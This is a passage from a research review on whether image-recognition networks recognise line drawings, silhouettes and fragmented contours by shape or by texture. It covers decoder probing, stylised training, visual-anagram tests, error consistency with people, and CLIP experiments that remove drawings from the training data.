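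The untrained network also shows a limit of the method. Its late layers arranged photographs and drawings more similarly than the trained network's did, even though it could not recognise anything, so similar arrangements do not establish that a network can recognise drawings.

### Did the drawings all become alike?

From the third pooling layer onwards, the representations of drawings and sketches increasingly clustered apart from those of photographs. They could have collapsed, so that every drawing produced nearly the same pattern and any remaining differences were noise. Or they could have shifted together to a different region while keeping the differences between, for example, a dog and a chair.

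Singer and colleagues trained linear decoders to separate natural objects from human-made ones. Each decoder trained on 36 pictures in one style and was tested on the other six, and the team repeated this 1,000 times with different selections. The decoders beat chance from the fourth pooling layer onwards on drawings and from the second onwards on sketches, so the late layers still held some information about the drawings.

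This is a modest amount of information. A network can separate natural from human-made objects without being able to tell a dog from a cat, and it may not need much shape information to do so. Human-made objects tend to have more straight lines, for example. The decoders succeeded with sketches one layer earlier than with photographs, which also suggests that a simple cue may have been enough.

A decoder trained on drawings also worked on sketches, but one trained on photographs did no better than chance on either drawings or sketches. This was true even when it used activity from the fourth pooling layer, where photographs and drawings were arranged most similarly. The layer evidently held information about drawings in a different form from information about photographs. But the test used only 42 objects, so it could have missed weak transfer.

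As a further check, 742 people looked at three objects at a time, all in the same style, and chose the odd one out. Objects that people tended to keep together counted as similar. The network's arrangement of the drawings matched people's from the third pooling layer through the late layers, though less closely than its arrangement of the photographs did. This is better evidence against a collapse because it compares all the objects rather than two broad groups. But people may have judged by where objects are usually found, and the team couldn't tell how much of the match came from simple visual features.

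### What retraining changed

If reliance on texture makes a network represent drawings and photographs differently, training it to rely less on texture should make the representations more similar. In the VGG-16 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, they were more similar from the fourth pooling layer onwards, but there was little improvement in earlier layers. The network correctly named 21 drawings, up from 6, and did just as well on photographs. Its improvement on sketches, from 1 to 6, was not statistically significant.

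Texture may not explain all of this gain. Stylised training changes every layer and gives the network more varied pictures, and Mummadi and colleagues showed that variety alone can make a network more robust. The network still misclassified half of the drawings, so reliance on texture is at most part of the problem.

Fine-tuning tested the early layers more directly. Singer and colleagues froze everything up to the fourth pooling layer and retrained the rest on ImageNet-Sketch, the collection of drawings from the web. Accuracy on their own drawings rose to 79%, as high as the original network's accuracy on photographs. The frozen layers had learned only from photographs, so they must have passed on enough information to name 33 of the 42 drawings. Singer and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly in how the late layers turn a representation into a category.

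The experiment supports that conclusion less firmly than the jump from 14% to 79% suggests. The retrained part includes three convolutional layers and all three fully connected ones, which hold about 94% of VGG-16's weights. It was trained on about 51,000 labelled drawings, so it could learn new combinations of lines that the original task had not required. Even a drawing's raw pixels contain everything needed to recognise it, given enough layers and training. The conclusion therefore depends on how much of the recognition work the frozen layers had already done. Retraining the same late layers on top of frozen random ones would help measure that.

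The original late layers may therefore have lacked features for recognising shape from lines, rather than just giving them too little weight. The decoder results don't rule this out, since separating natural from human-made objects is a much easier task.

Sketches remained hard, at 9 of 42. Singer and colleagues suggest that the network had little practice with simplified drawings, because most of those in ImageNet-Sketch are detailed. Alternatively, sketches may require the network to combine the parts of an object into a global shape, which convolutional networks do poorly. Fine-tuning on rough sketches would help decide between these explanations.

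These results come from one main network and 42 objects. Singer, Seeliger and Hebart (2020) suggested in an earlier version of the study, *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks*, that fully connected layers might be the cause. The 2022 study tested this with vNet, which has only convolutional layers. In vNet, the similarity between photographs and drawings also fell, though less, and accuracy still dropped. Fully connected layers may therefore make the problem worse, but they aren't its only cause.

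### Shape in networks that answer by texture

To find shape information that the networks' answers might not reveal, Hermann and colleagues trained linear decoders on the activity of a frozen AlexNet and a frozen ResNet-50 as they processed cue-conflict images. The decoders had to identify either the shape or the texture from the usual 16 categories. The table compares their scores at the last convolutional layer with how often each network itself gave the shape answer.

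| Network | Shape decoder | Texture decoder | Network's own shape answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% | 15.7% |

In AlexNet, the decoder could read shape more accurately than texture, although the network itself classified images more by texture. The decoder's accuracy for shape fell across AlexNet's fully connected layers and at ResNet-50's final pooling step, which averages activity over the whole image. Both drops fit Singer and colleagues' finding that the problem arises late in the network.

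The decoders may have scored higher because they had already seen many of the test objects, and recognising the outline of a particular cat is easier than recognising cats in general. Each decoder trained on about 60% of the images and was tested on the rest, which contained either a shape picture or a texture picture held out of training. Judging by the sizes of these sets, about three-quarters of the test images showed an object that the decoder had seen in training with another texture.

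Another of the team's tests avoids this overlap. For each image, they found the five images with the most similar network activity, leaving out any made from the same shape or texture picture. In a related ResNet-50, the category predicted from these neighbours matched only the texture for 60.5% of images and only the shape for 4.3%. In AlexNet, the figures were 12.6% and 10.2%. A decoder can find shape in ResNet-50 by weighting the right units, but texture has far more effect on which images produce similar activity. This is close to what Baker and colleagues mean by "overshadowed".

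### Knowing where the object is without knowing what it is

A network may also represent an object's outline without connecting it to a category. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tested this by training a three-layer convolutional read-out module on the activity of a frozen ResNet-50. One version was trained to mark which pixels belonged to an object, in effect drawing its silhouette, and another to give the category of every pixel. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area the two cover together, averaged over the classes.

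| ResNet-50 | Silhouette, photographs | Categories, photographs | Silhouette, stylised pictures | Categories, stylised pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, frozen | 58.0 | 6.0 | | |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 79.8 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, frozen | 76.4 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 26.4 |
| Whole network trained for this task | 82.2 | 68.1 | | |

On photographs, the silhouettes read out from the frozen ImageNet network were almost as good as those from a network trained for the task. This doesn't show that the ImageNet network uses shape to recognise anything, because fur and colour also reveal which pixels belong to a dog. Stylised pictures remove those cues. On them, the ImageNet network still gave some indication of where the object was, but hardly any of what it was. Even the network trained on stylised pictures did much better on the silhouette than on the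 categories. If the read-out modules were trained only on ordinary photographs, part of the drop may come from testing them on a different kind of image.

The scores also depend on the strength of the read-out. With one convolutional layer in the read-out instead of three, the silhouette score on photographs was 70.6 for the frozen ImageNet network and 48.0 for the untrained one. The two extra layers added about ten points to both scores, so part of each score reflects what the read-out itself learned.

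Islam and colleagues also estimated how many units encode each cue. They gave the network pairs of pictures that shared a shape but not a texture, or the reverse, and measured how strongly each unit's responses to the two pictures were correlated. Of the 2,048 units at the end of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, they attributed 349 to shape and 692 to texture. Training on stylised images raised the shape count to 536 and lowered the texture count to 477, with almost all of the change in the last two of the network's five stages. But the same method attributes 276 units to shape in the BagNet with 9-by-9-pixel patches, which are too small to contain an object's whole silhouette. The shape count therefore includes much more than global shape, so the differences between networks are more informative than the totals.

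### Do networks group drawings as people do?

Networks that have trouble naming drawings may still respond similarly to drawings that people find similar. Mukherjee and Rogers (2024), in *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks*, showed 85 people sketches of birds, dogs, cars and chairs that non-artists had made in a drawing game. People chose which of two sketches was more like a third. The researchers used these choices to place all 128 sketches on a two-dimensional map, then used regression to predict each sketch's position from activity in a late layer of each of five networks. They repeated the experiment with 40 people and 64 abstract shapes that don't look like any familiar object.

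| Network | Variance explained, sketches | Variance explained, abstract shapes |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56% | 72% |
| VGG-19 | 63% | 76% |
| ResNet-18 | 73% | 68% |
| Vision transformer trained on categories | 43% | 64% |
| Vision transformer trained on images with captions (CLIP) | 84% | 79% |

The sketch results are hard to read as evidence about shape. Category labels alone, with no visual information, explained 91% of the variance, more than any network did. People had evidently recognised the birds and put them together. Adding a network's activity to a model that already included the category labels, a list of the object's parts and some simple image measurements explained at most one more percentage point.

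The abstract shapes are more informative, because neither people nor networks could rely on a familiar category. All five networks explained at least 64% of the variance, so their late layers contain information about the form of unfamiliar line drawings. However, fitting the regression set the weights on that information, just as training a decoder does. When Mukherjee and Rogers used the networks' own distances for the sketches, without fitting, none of the networks predicted people's choices as well as people agreed with one another.

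### Does the network use what a decoder finds?

A decoder is trained separately from the network, so it can succeed by using activity that the network's later layers don't use. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of decoder studies, treats this disconnect as a main limitation of the method. Studies that also interfered with the activity had mixed results. Some found that decoders had identified features the model used, and others found that removing easily decoded information did little harm to the model's performance.

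In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues tested whether language models use the information they contain. They trained a linear decoder to find a property such as a word's part of speech, removed the pattern of activity that the decoder relied on, and repeated this with new decoders. They then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. How well a decoder could read a property was a poor predictor of how much the model depended on it.

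The test needs a control, because removing anything from a network's activity may do damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the full procedure: confirming that the information is there, removing it, comparing the loss with that from removing the same amount of random information, and checking that putting the information back restores performance. For example, removing shape information from a layer of VGG-16 might lower its accuracy on photographs from 79% to 50%, while removing random information lowers it only to 76%. The network must then have been using something that was removed with the shape information. If both removals lowered accuracy only to 76%, the decoder would have found information that the network hardly used.

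*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal activity, describes a complementary test called activation patching. The researcher copies part of the activity from one input into the network while it processes another, rather than removing information. For drawings, the researcher could copy the shape-related activity from a photograph of a dog while the network processes an outline that it calls "envelope". If the answer changed to "dog", the late layers would be able to use shape in the form that photographs produce. The failure on drawings would then come from the form of the information rather than from the weight that the late layers give to shape.

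The vision experiments don't establish whether the original networks used the shape information they contained. Islam and colleagues deleted units and found that keeping the shape units worked better for the network trained on stylised pictures, while keeping the texture units worked better for the one trained on ImageNet. But they measured the performance of a newly trained read-out module, not the network's own answers. Singer and colleagues' fine-tuning shows that new late layers can use what the early layers provide, but it doesn't show that the original late layers did.

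The original networks probably use some shape in photographs, since a basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled small tiles of each picture. Such networks may use local shape when it comes with shading and a filled surface, as in a photograph, but not when the same contour is a thin black line. This would also explain why decoders could extract information about drawings from VGG-16, but decoders trained on photographs didn't transfer to drawings.

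## Does a model that recognises an outline use the whole shape?

A silhouette has no colour, surface detail or background, so a network that names one correctly must have used some of its shape. But it may have needed very little of it, since a hooked beak can be enough for "flamingo" and a pair of wheels for "bicycle", wherever they are in the picture. The network could have responded to global shape (the arrangement of all the parts) or only to the local shape of a few short stretches of contour, and its answer would be correct either way.

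A classifier could have detectors for wheels, saddles and handlebars, and add a point to its "bicycle" score whenever one responds, regardless of position. It would name every ordinary bicycle silhouette correctly, but it would also answer "bicycle" if someone cut up the silhouette and put the wheels on top of the handlebars. To detect such a classifier, researchers rearrange an object's parts, or disrupt its contour while keeping the arrangement, and compare the effect on networks with the effect on people.

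### Scrambled parts and jagged edges

VGG-19's mistakes led Baker and colleagues to suspect that it relied on local shape. One of their silhouettes showed a bear with its outline simplified to mostly straight lines. People had no trouble recognising it, but VGG-19's top five answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but are not shaped like a bear. It also labelled an electric guitar as a shovel, a hatchet or an assault rifle.

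To test the idea, the team chose six silhouettes that VGG-19 could classify: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They made one version of each by rearranging its parts while keeping most of the local contour, and another by keeping the overall form but giving the contour a sawtooth edge. Ten students wrote down what they saw in the first set, and ten others did the same for the second.

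| Version of the six silhouettes | VGG-19, correct within five guesses | People, after one second | People, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 28% | 37% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

(The paper's text gives 23% for people's brief view of the rearranged objects, but the scores it lists for the six objects average 28%, which matches its abstract.)

Among the rearranged objects, VGG-19 misclassified only the shirt, giving it labels that included "sweatshirt" and "suit". It often labelled the objects with sawtooth edges as curly-haired dogs such as poodles.

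The contrast comes from only six objects and one network, VGG-19. Rearranging the parts also had some effect on the network, which on average gave the correct label 2.26 times as much probability for the intact silhouettes as for the rearranged ones. People may have done badly partly because of how they understood the task. All of them remarked that the rearranged objects weren't real examples of their category, and one reported seeing "pieces of a broken guitar" in the violin. The network had no way to reject an image like this, because it always ranks its labels. How people understood the task can't explain every error, though, since nobody named the rearranged hammer even with unlimited time.

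The sawtooth edge is harder to interpret because a jagged outline resembles curly fur. This misleading cue may have determined VGG-19's answers even if the network also had some information about the object's overall form. The experiment supports the claim that local contour dominated VGG-19's answers, which is narrower than Baker and colleagues' conclusion that these networks have no access to global shape.

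### Animals with one half reversed

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, disrupted the arrangement of parts in animal silhouettes without adding jagged edges. They cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped one half from left to right and rejoined the halves. A bear's head might then face left above legs walking right. The result keeps nearly all of the local contour and still looks like a single solid object.

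Biscione and colleagues include such pictures in their toolbox. They write that people do much worse on them than on intact pictures, while networks typically do about equally well on both.

The flip has no effect on a symmetrical shape, as Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Half of an animal may also be enough to identify it, such as the half with an elephant's trunk, so a network that still answers "elephant" after the flip has made no obvious mistake. A steady score shows that the network's answers don't depend on how the two halves fit together, but not whether the network could use that information if it had to.

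### Joining the fragments of a contour

Lonnqvist and colleagues broke the contour into short segments or dots. Fifty people took their test, 25 with segments and 25 with dots. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the person chose one of 12 categories. Everyone began with the sparsest pictures and worked up to the complete contours and colour photographs.

In this order, people saw the same objects repeatedly, which could have helped them with the fuller pictures. The team therefore tested ten new people on only the densest fragments, the complete contours and the photographs. The new group did as well as the original one, although a modest effect could go undetected with so few people.

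The team also tested 1,038 models, about half of which it had trained itself. For models with ImageNet labels, it converted the answers into the 12 categories to get a zero-shot score. For every model, it also trained a linear decoder on the activity of the second-to-last layer, using 120 new fragmented pictures made from ImageNet photographs. The table gives approximate accuracies, calculated from the curves the team fitted to the results for people and for existing models. Guessing would give 8.3%.

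| Share of the contour elements | People | Models, zero-shot | Models with a decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

With about a third of the elements, people were right half the time, while zero-shot models did little better than guessing. According to the paper's summary, models were barely above chance at this level even with a decoder, but on the fitted curve their accuracy is about four times chance.

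With the fewest elements, models with decoders were as accurate as people, though the decoders had been trained on equally sparse pictures and people had not. People did better than the models as more of the contour was shown, gaining about 62 percentage points from the sparsest fragments to the densest, while the models gained about 19.

GPT-4o, a multimodal model, came much closer to human performance. It received the same instructions as the human participants and used no decoder. It was the best zero-shot model by a large margin, and Lonnqvist and colleagues describe its performance as nearly indistinguishable from that of people.

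People did better with segments, which show the contour's direction, than with dots, by about two standard deviations. Models also did better with segments, by 0.8 standard deviations zero-shot and 1.5 with a decoder. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference in accuracy "integration bias" and treat it as a sign that an observer joins the fragments into a contour. However, a segment's direction would also help a network that recognises only local shape.

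### What larger training sets seem to add

Among models with decoders, accuracy on the fragments correlated at 0.81 with the number of different images in the training set. Training-set size can therefore account for about two-thirds of the variation. The type of network mattered little. Among models trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, convolutional networks averaged 32% and transformers 31%.

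The correlation covers networks trained on anywhere from about 500 pictures to five billion. A network that has seen only 500 pictures will do badly on most tests, so part of the correlation may reflect general ability. Integration bias may reflect general ability too. It rose with training-set size, but in a subset of 50 models it also correlated at 0.67 with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It may be one of many things that improve as models get better at recognising objects, which would be weaker than the title's claim that contour integration "underlies" human-like vision.

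A year later, the same team was more cautious. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) report that networks integrate contours as people do only at coarse scales, and that this seems not to depend on how well the networks recognise objects overall. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.67.

Training experiments by Lonnqvist and colleagues are better evidence of cause and effect. They trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet photographs and fragmented versions of the same pictures. The networks became better at recognising the fragments and slightly worse at recognising colour photographs, and they had a stronger shape bias than the network Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylised pictures. Training on complete contours had little or no such effect, so the team rules out the unfamiliar look of contour pictures as the cause.

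But networks trained on photographs and dots also had a stronger shape bias than the stylised network. Dots don't show direction, so learning to join aligned segments can't be the only cause. Images made of dots or segments lack surface detail and have little information in any small area, which may lead a network to combine evidence over larger distances.

### Complete contours that networks could read

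Lonnqvist and colleagues report that most of the existing models they tested scored at ceiling on complete contours, as people did. This seems to contradict the finding that earlier networks nearly always failed on outlines and edge images.

The report of near-perfect scores does not apply to every network. Herzog and colleagues write that some struggled with the complete contours, and the averages in the 2025 paper suggest that this was common in some families. The test had 18 sets of fragmented pictures, one of complete contours and one of photographs. If every set counts equally, a network that guessed on all the fragments and made no errors on the other two sets would average 17.5%. The 75 ResNets tested zero-shot averaged 12%, and the best reached 18%, so most of them must have fallen short of a perfect score on the contours, the photographs or both. Some of these may have been networks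 that the team had trained on small collections. The Swin transformers averaged 20%, which is compatible with perfect scores on both the contours and the photographs.

The networks that did succeed had an easier test than most line-drawing tests. They chose among 12 categories instead of 1,000. Eleven of the 12 were human-made objects, which VGG-19 had recognised in silhouette more often than animals. The contours came from photographs without backgrounds, so they had accurate proportions and no lines from scenery. The software also recorded the strength of each edge, whereas a line drawing may use the same black line for a faint crease and the object's boundary.

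Networks averaged only 23% on edge images in the 2020 data with 16 choices, so the short list of categories can't be the whole explanation. The 2020 pictures included furry animals, and the networks tested on them had trained only on ImageNet, while many of the models here had seen far more images. Testing the same models on both sets of pictures would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

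### The same tiles, a wolf or an elephant

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that a network can't pass by recognising separate parts. Each pair of pictures uses the same 16 square tiles, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A classifier that only adds up evidence from the separate tiles will give both pictures the same answer, so it can name at most one correctly. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing succeeds on 1 pair in 81, or 1.2%.

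The team made these "visual anagrams" with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by a written description. At each step, the program estimated the noise twice, first with the tiles in one order and a description of a wolf, then with the tiles in the other order and a description of an elephant. It rearranged the second estimate to match the first order and added the two together before removing noise. The tiles therefore developed into parts of both animals.

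The table shows four of the 86 models. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and SigLIP learned to match images with captions.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | Pairs with both pictures correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| Vision transformer trained on category labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP | 75.0% | 77.8% |

SigLIP and the transformer trained on labels have the same basic design and nearly the same accuracy on photographs, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs. All the scores are consistent with a total of 72 pairs, one for each ordered pairing of the nine categories. If that total is right, the 95% intervals would be 67% to 86% for SigLIP and 15% to 35% for the other transformer, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The highest-scoring models approached people's score.

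Training on stylised pictures, which raises shape bias, barely changed the anagram score. Across all the models, shape bias accounted for only 41% of the variation in anagram scores. A network can evidently learn to rely more on contours than on surfaces without learning much about how the parts fit together.

A model could still solve a pair from a local feature, because each arrangement creates new borders between tiles where a recognisable one could form. BagNets can detect small features at these borders, but the three in the study solved only 1% to 6% of the pairs. This rules out features that fit into a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, but not larger ones, such as a trunk that runs across two neighbouring tiles and would identify the elephant without the rest of its body.

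Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in DINOv2, a vision transformer, one layer at a time, so that each patch received information only from patches one or two steps away. This sharply reduced the anagram score, especially in the middle layers. Blocking only the nearby patches made almost no difference. The transformer trained on labels depended less on distant patches than DINOv2 did.

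The anagram result is stronger evidence than a decoder could provide, because it shows that information from distant parts of the picture affects DINOv2's answer. It doesn't show how many parts the network combines. The anagrams also look like paintings, with shading and brushwork, so a model that solves them may still have trouble with thin black lines.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Athreya and Malladi present their silhouette test as a measure of closure, the Gestalt principle that people see an incomplete figure as a whole. They argue that a model must recognise a silhouette by its global shape because it has no texture or interior detail. Baker and colleagues' experiment contradicts this. After they rearranged a silhouette's parts, VGG-19 usually still had the right label among its guesses.

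Models' mistakes on silhouettes are more informative than their accuracy. Error consistency (κ) between pairs of people averaged 0.489. The table compares this with κ between each model and the group of ten people.

| Model | Accuracy on 80 silhouettes | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained on category labels | 76.2% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
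| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |

GPT-5.5 and the transformer trained on labels named the same share of silhouettes correctly, but GPT-5.5 was much more likely to fail on the silhouettes that people got wrong. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reached the level of error consistency found between people. The other 30 models that outscored people did not, and half of them had less than about 78% of that level. Across all 45 models, accuracy and error consistency were weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.38.

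As with edge images, a difference in accuracy between a model and people lowers the highest possible κ for silhouettes, although Athreya and Malladi write that accuracy leaves κ free to vary. Some of the most accurate models may therefore have a low κ partly because they succeed on silhouettes that people find hard. This can't explain the difference in κ between two models with the same accuracy, such as GPT-5.5 and the transformer.

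A model can also use the arrangement of parts and still make mistakes that are less human-like than another model's. A SigLIP model solved 78% of the anagram pairs, but a SigLIP model of the same size had a lower κ on silhouettes than CLIP (0.365 against 0.453). A high κ doesn't prove that a model uses global shape either, since observers who use different parts of the contour may fail on the same ambiguous silhouettes.

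### Missing from the models, or learned with enough data?

Some vision models use how parts fit together. DINOv2 and SigLIP solved most of the anagrams, which a network limited to small patches can't do. An ordinary ResNet-50 solved 17% of the pairs, compared with the 1.2% expected from guessing, so training on ImageNet gives a network some sensitivity to arrangement. Still, Baker and colleagues may have been right to suspect in 2018 that convolutional networks can't learn to classify by global shape alone, even with training designed to teach it.

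The other reading, that models acquire global shape with enough data, fits these results better. GPT-4o's success with fragments supports it, as does the finding that accuracy rises with training-set size. But the models that do well differ from the others in more than the amount of data. SigLIP trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, and it also learned a different task. Doshi and colleagues attribute the high anagram scores to training without category labels or with captions, while Lonnqvist and colleagues emphasise the size of the training set. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train the same network for different tasks on the same pictures.

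The kind of training picture may matter too. Lonnqvist and colleagues point out that photographers usually choose a clear view of an object, whereas in daily life people often see objects partly hidden behind others. A network trained on clear views rarely has to recognise a half-hidden chair, so it may not learn as well how the visible pieces belong together. If so, a smaller set of more cluttered scenes might teach global shape better than another billion photographs of unobstructed objects.

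A model that can use global shape may still rely on a single part when that part is enough. Solving an anagram requires some information about how the parts are arranged, but recognising an elephant's silhouette may require only the trunk. Testing the same models on both the anagrams and the silhouettes with one half reversed would help to show whether models that can use arrangement normally do so. If a model solved most of the anagrams but lost no accuracy on the half-reversed silhouettes, it would be able to use the arrangement of parts but would not normally depend on it.

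## Do models trained on web images generalise to drawings, or have they seen them?

Most of the models that do well on silhouettes and fragmented contours were trained on images from the web, which is full of sketches, clip art and logos. Line drawings are out of distribution for a network trained on ImageNet, because nearly all of its training images are photographs. A web-scale model, trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, may have seen many line drawings during training. Its high score could therefore mean that it recognises shape in an unfamiliar kind of image, or only that its training data included similar images.

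*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many "renditions", meaning sketches, paintings, clip art and similar pictures, two training sets contain. By this estimate, renditions make up 1.2% of ImageNet's training set and 13.9% of LAION-200M, a set of about 200 million captioned web pictures. Counting only the pictures that software classified as renditions with near certainty lowers the figures to 0.4% and 7.9%. Even the lower figure for LAION-200M means 16 million renditions, about 12 times the number of pictures in ImageNet's whole training set. Removing the renditions from ImageNet made no significant difference to how well a ResNet-50 recognised renditions.

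### How CLIP learns and how researchers test it

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns a caption into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained both networks on 400 million captioned web pictures so that each picture's numbers would be close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a picture, a researcher writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the category whose caption has the numbers closest to the picture's.

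Papers call CLIP's classification zero-shot because CLIP gets no labelled examples for the test, but it may still have trained on drawings. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) note in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* that OpenAI's standard captions include wordings for sketches and paintings. The usual procedure averages the numbers CLIP computes for all the wordings of a category, so a drawing of a dog is compared partly with a caption about a drawing of a dog.

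### Removing the look-alikes

CLIP might have seen the test pictures during training. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, the larger collection from which LAION-200M comes, for near-copies of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. They scored the similarity of two pictures, up to a maximum of 1, by comparing the numbers a CLIP model gives them. LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1% of the drawings, and ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of 0.04%.

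CLIP was more accurate on drawings that had a close match in its training data. It correctly named up to 69% of those with a near-copy, but only 35% of those whose closest match had a similarity of 0.38. Near-copies were so rare, however, that if CLIP had named them only as often as it named other drawings, its total score would have fallen by less than one percentage point. The matches also may not have caused the higher accuracy, since a clear drawing of a popular animal is likely both to have many matches and to be easy to recognise.

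The team therefore removed similar pictures from LAION and retrained CLIP on the rest. For each test drawing, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was closer to the drawing than that. For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a drawing of a teapot has a similarity of 0.6, and LAION contains teapots at 0.55, 0.7 and 0.95, the rule deletes the teapots at 0.7 and 0.95. The remaining LAION pictures are no closer to any test drawing than the closest ImageNet picture is.

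| Training pictures | Number | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | 201.0 million | 68.7% | 50.2% |
| Without look-alikes of ImageNet-Sketch | 192.6 million | 68.3% | 44.8% |
| Without look-alikes of six test sets | 188.6 million | 68.1% | 44.1% |

Removing 8.3 million training images that resembled those in ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test by 5.4 percentage points. Networks trained only on ImageNet that match CLIP on photographs would be expected to score about 14% on the drawings, so most of CLIP's advantage remained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the similar images were not the main reason for CLIP's success, and that it had learned more general features from a large and varied training set.

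They also pointed out that their rule deletes only pictures much like the test picture. If the test picture is a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats and other animals remain, and CLIP could have learned from those how sketches represent objects.

### Removing every rendition

A year later, the same researchers and two new colleagues found that the pruned training set still contained at least 11 million renditions. The pruning had removed the drawings closest to the test, but CLIP still had many others to train on.

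To remove renditions of every kind, the team first labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They decided mainly by texture. A picture with fine surface detail counted as natural, even if it had a watermark, and one with flat or simplified surfaces counted as a rendition. They trained a classifier on 13,000 of these labels and set its confidence threshold so that 98% of the decisions it accepted were right. This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million pictures, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. The team left out nearly two-thirds of the collection because those pictures fell below this threshold.

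They then trained new CLIP models on sets of 57 million pictures with and without renditions. The table shows average accuracy on five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets. ImageNet-Sketch is one of the seven, but the paper shows separate scores for it only in graphs.

| Training pictures (57 million in each set) | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
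| 13 million replaced with renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6% | 40.7% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost nearly half of its accuracy on renditions and almost none on natural images. The test sets contain stray photographs, and the team found 49 natural images among 1,000 ImageNet-Sketch pictures they checked by hand. The loss was slightly larger after they cleaned the test sets. On the cleaned rendition sets, the model trained on natural images scored 17.8% and the one trained on a random sample scored 39.6%.

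More photographs did not close the gap. The team repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, the model trained on natural images was only about 40% as accurate as the other model on most of the cleaned rendition sets. LAION-Natural is about 44 times as large as ImageNet's training set, so even that many photographs are evidently not enough to make CLIP good at drawings.

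Training on photographs does help the model recognise renditions. Its score of 22% is far above chance, which is below 1% on test sets with 200 or more categories. Models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions. However, the experiment didn't control which objects appeared in the two kinds of training picture. If LAION-Natural had few pictures of some of the test objects, accuracy would fall for a reason unrelated to style. This is unlikely to explain so large a loss, because scores stayed steady on natural test sets, which mostly use the same categories.

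Mayilvahanan and colleagues present the 2024 result as a direct challenge to their 2023 conclusion, but the measurements are compatible. CLIP's accuracy fell only a little when the 2023 experiment removed training images close to the test drawings, and much more when the 2024 experiment removed all drawings and other renditions. This suggests that CLIP needed some renditions in its training data, but not close matches to each test drawing. The later study refutes the idea that the 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch showed how well CLIP handles an unfamiliar kind of picture.

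### Can other styles prepare a network for sketches?

A network that has never seen a sketch may have seen clip art or paintings, which also simplify surfaces. Kempf and colleagues tested whether seeing such pictures helps by training small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of images. They combined captioned ImageNet photographs with pictures from DomainNet, which shows the same 345 categories as photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. The test used 15 categories, including axe, banana, lion and saxophone, but the models had to choose among all 345, so random guessing would be right 0.3% of the time. For each test style, the mixtures were about the same size, except that the photograph-only set was slightly smaller.

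| Training pictures | Accuracy on sketches | Accuracy on doodles |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% | 0.8% |
| Photographs and the other four styles | 30.1% | 4.8% |
| Photographs, and the test style for the other 330 categories | 19.2% | 2.0% |
| Photographs, the other four styles, and the test style for the other 330 categories | 28.1% | 1.7% |
| The same, with the 15 tested categories added in the test style | 44.3% | 51.5% |

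Training on other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, even though the training data included no DomainNet sketches. Most of the gain came from clip art and paintings, while infographics and doodles helped little or slightly lowered accuracy. The network still scored 14 points below one that had also trained on sketches of the tested categories. Training on varied styles therefore produces some generalisation to a new style, but less than training on sketches directly.

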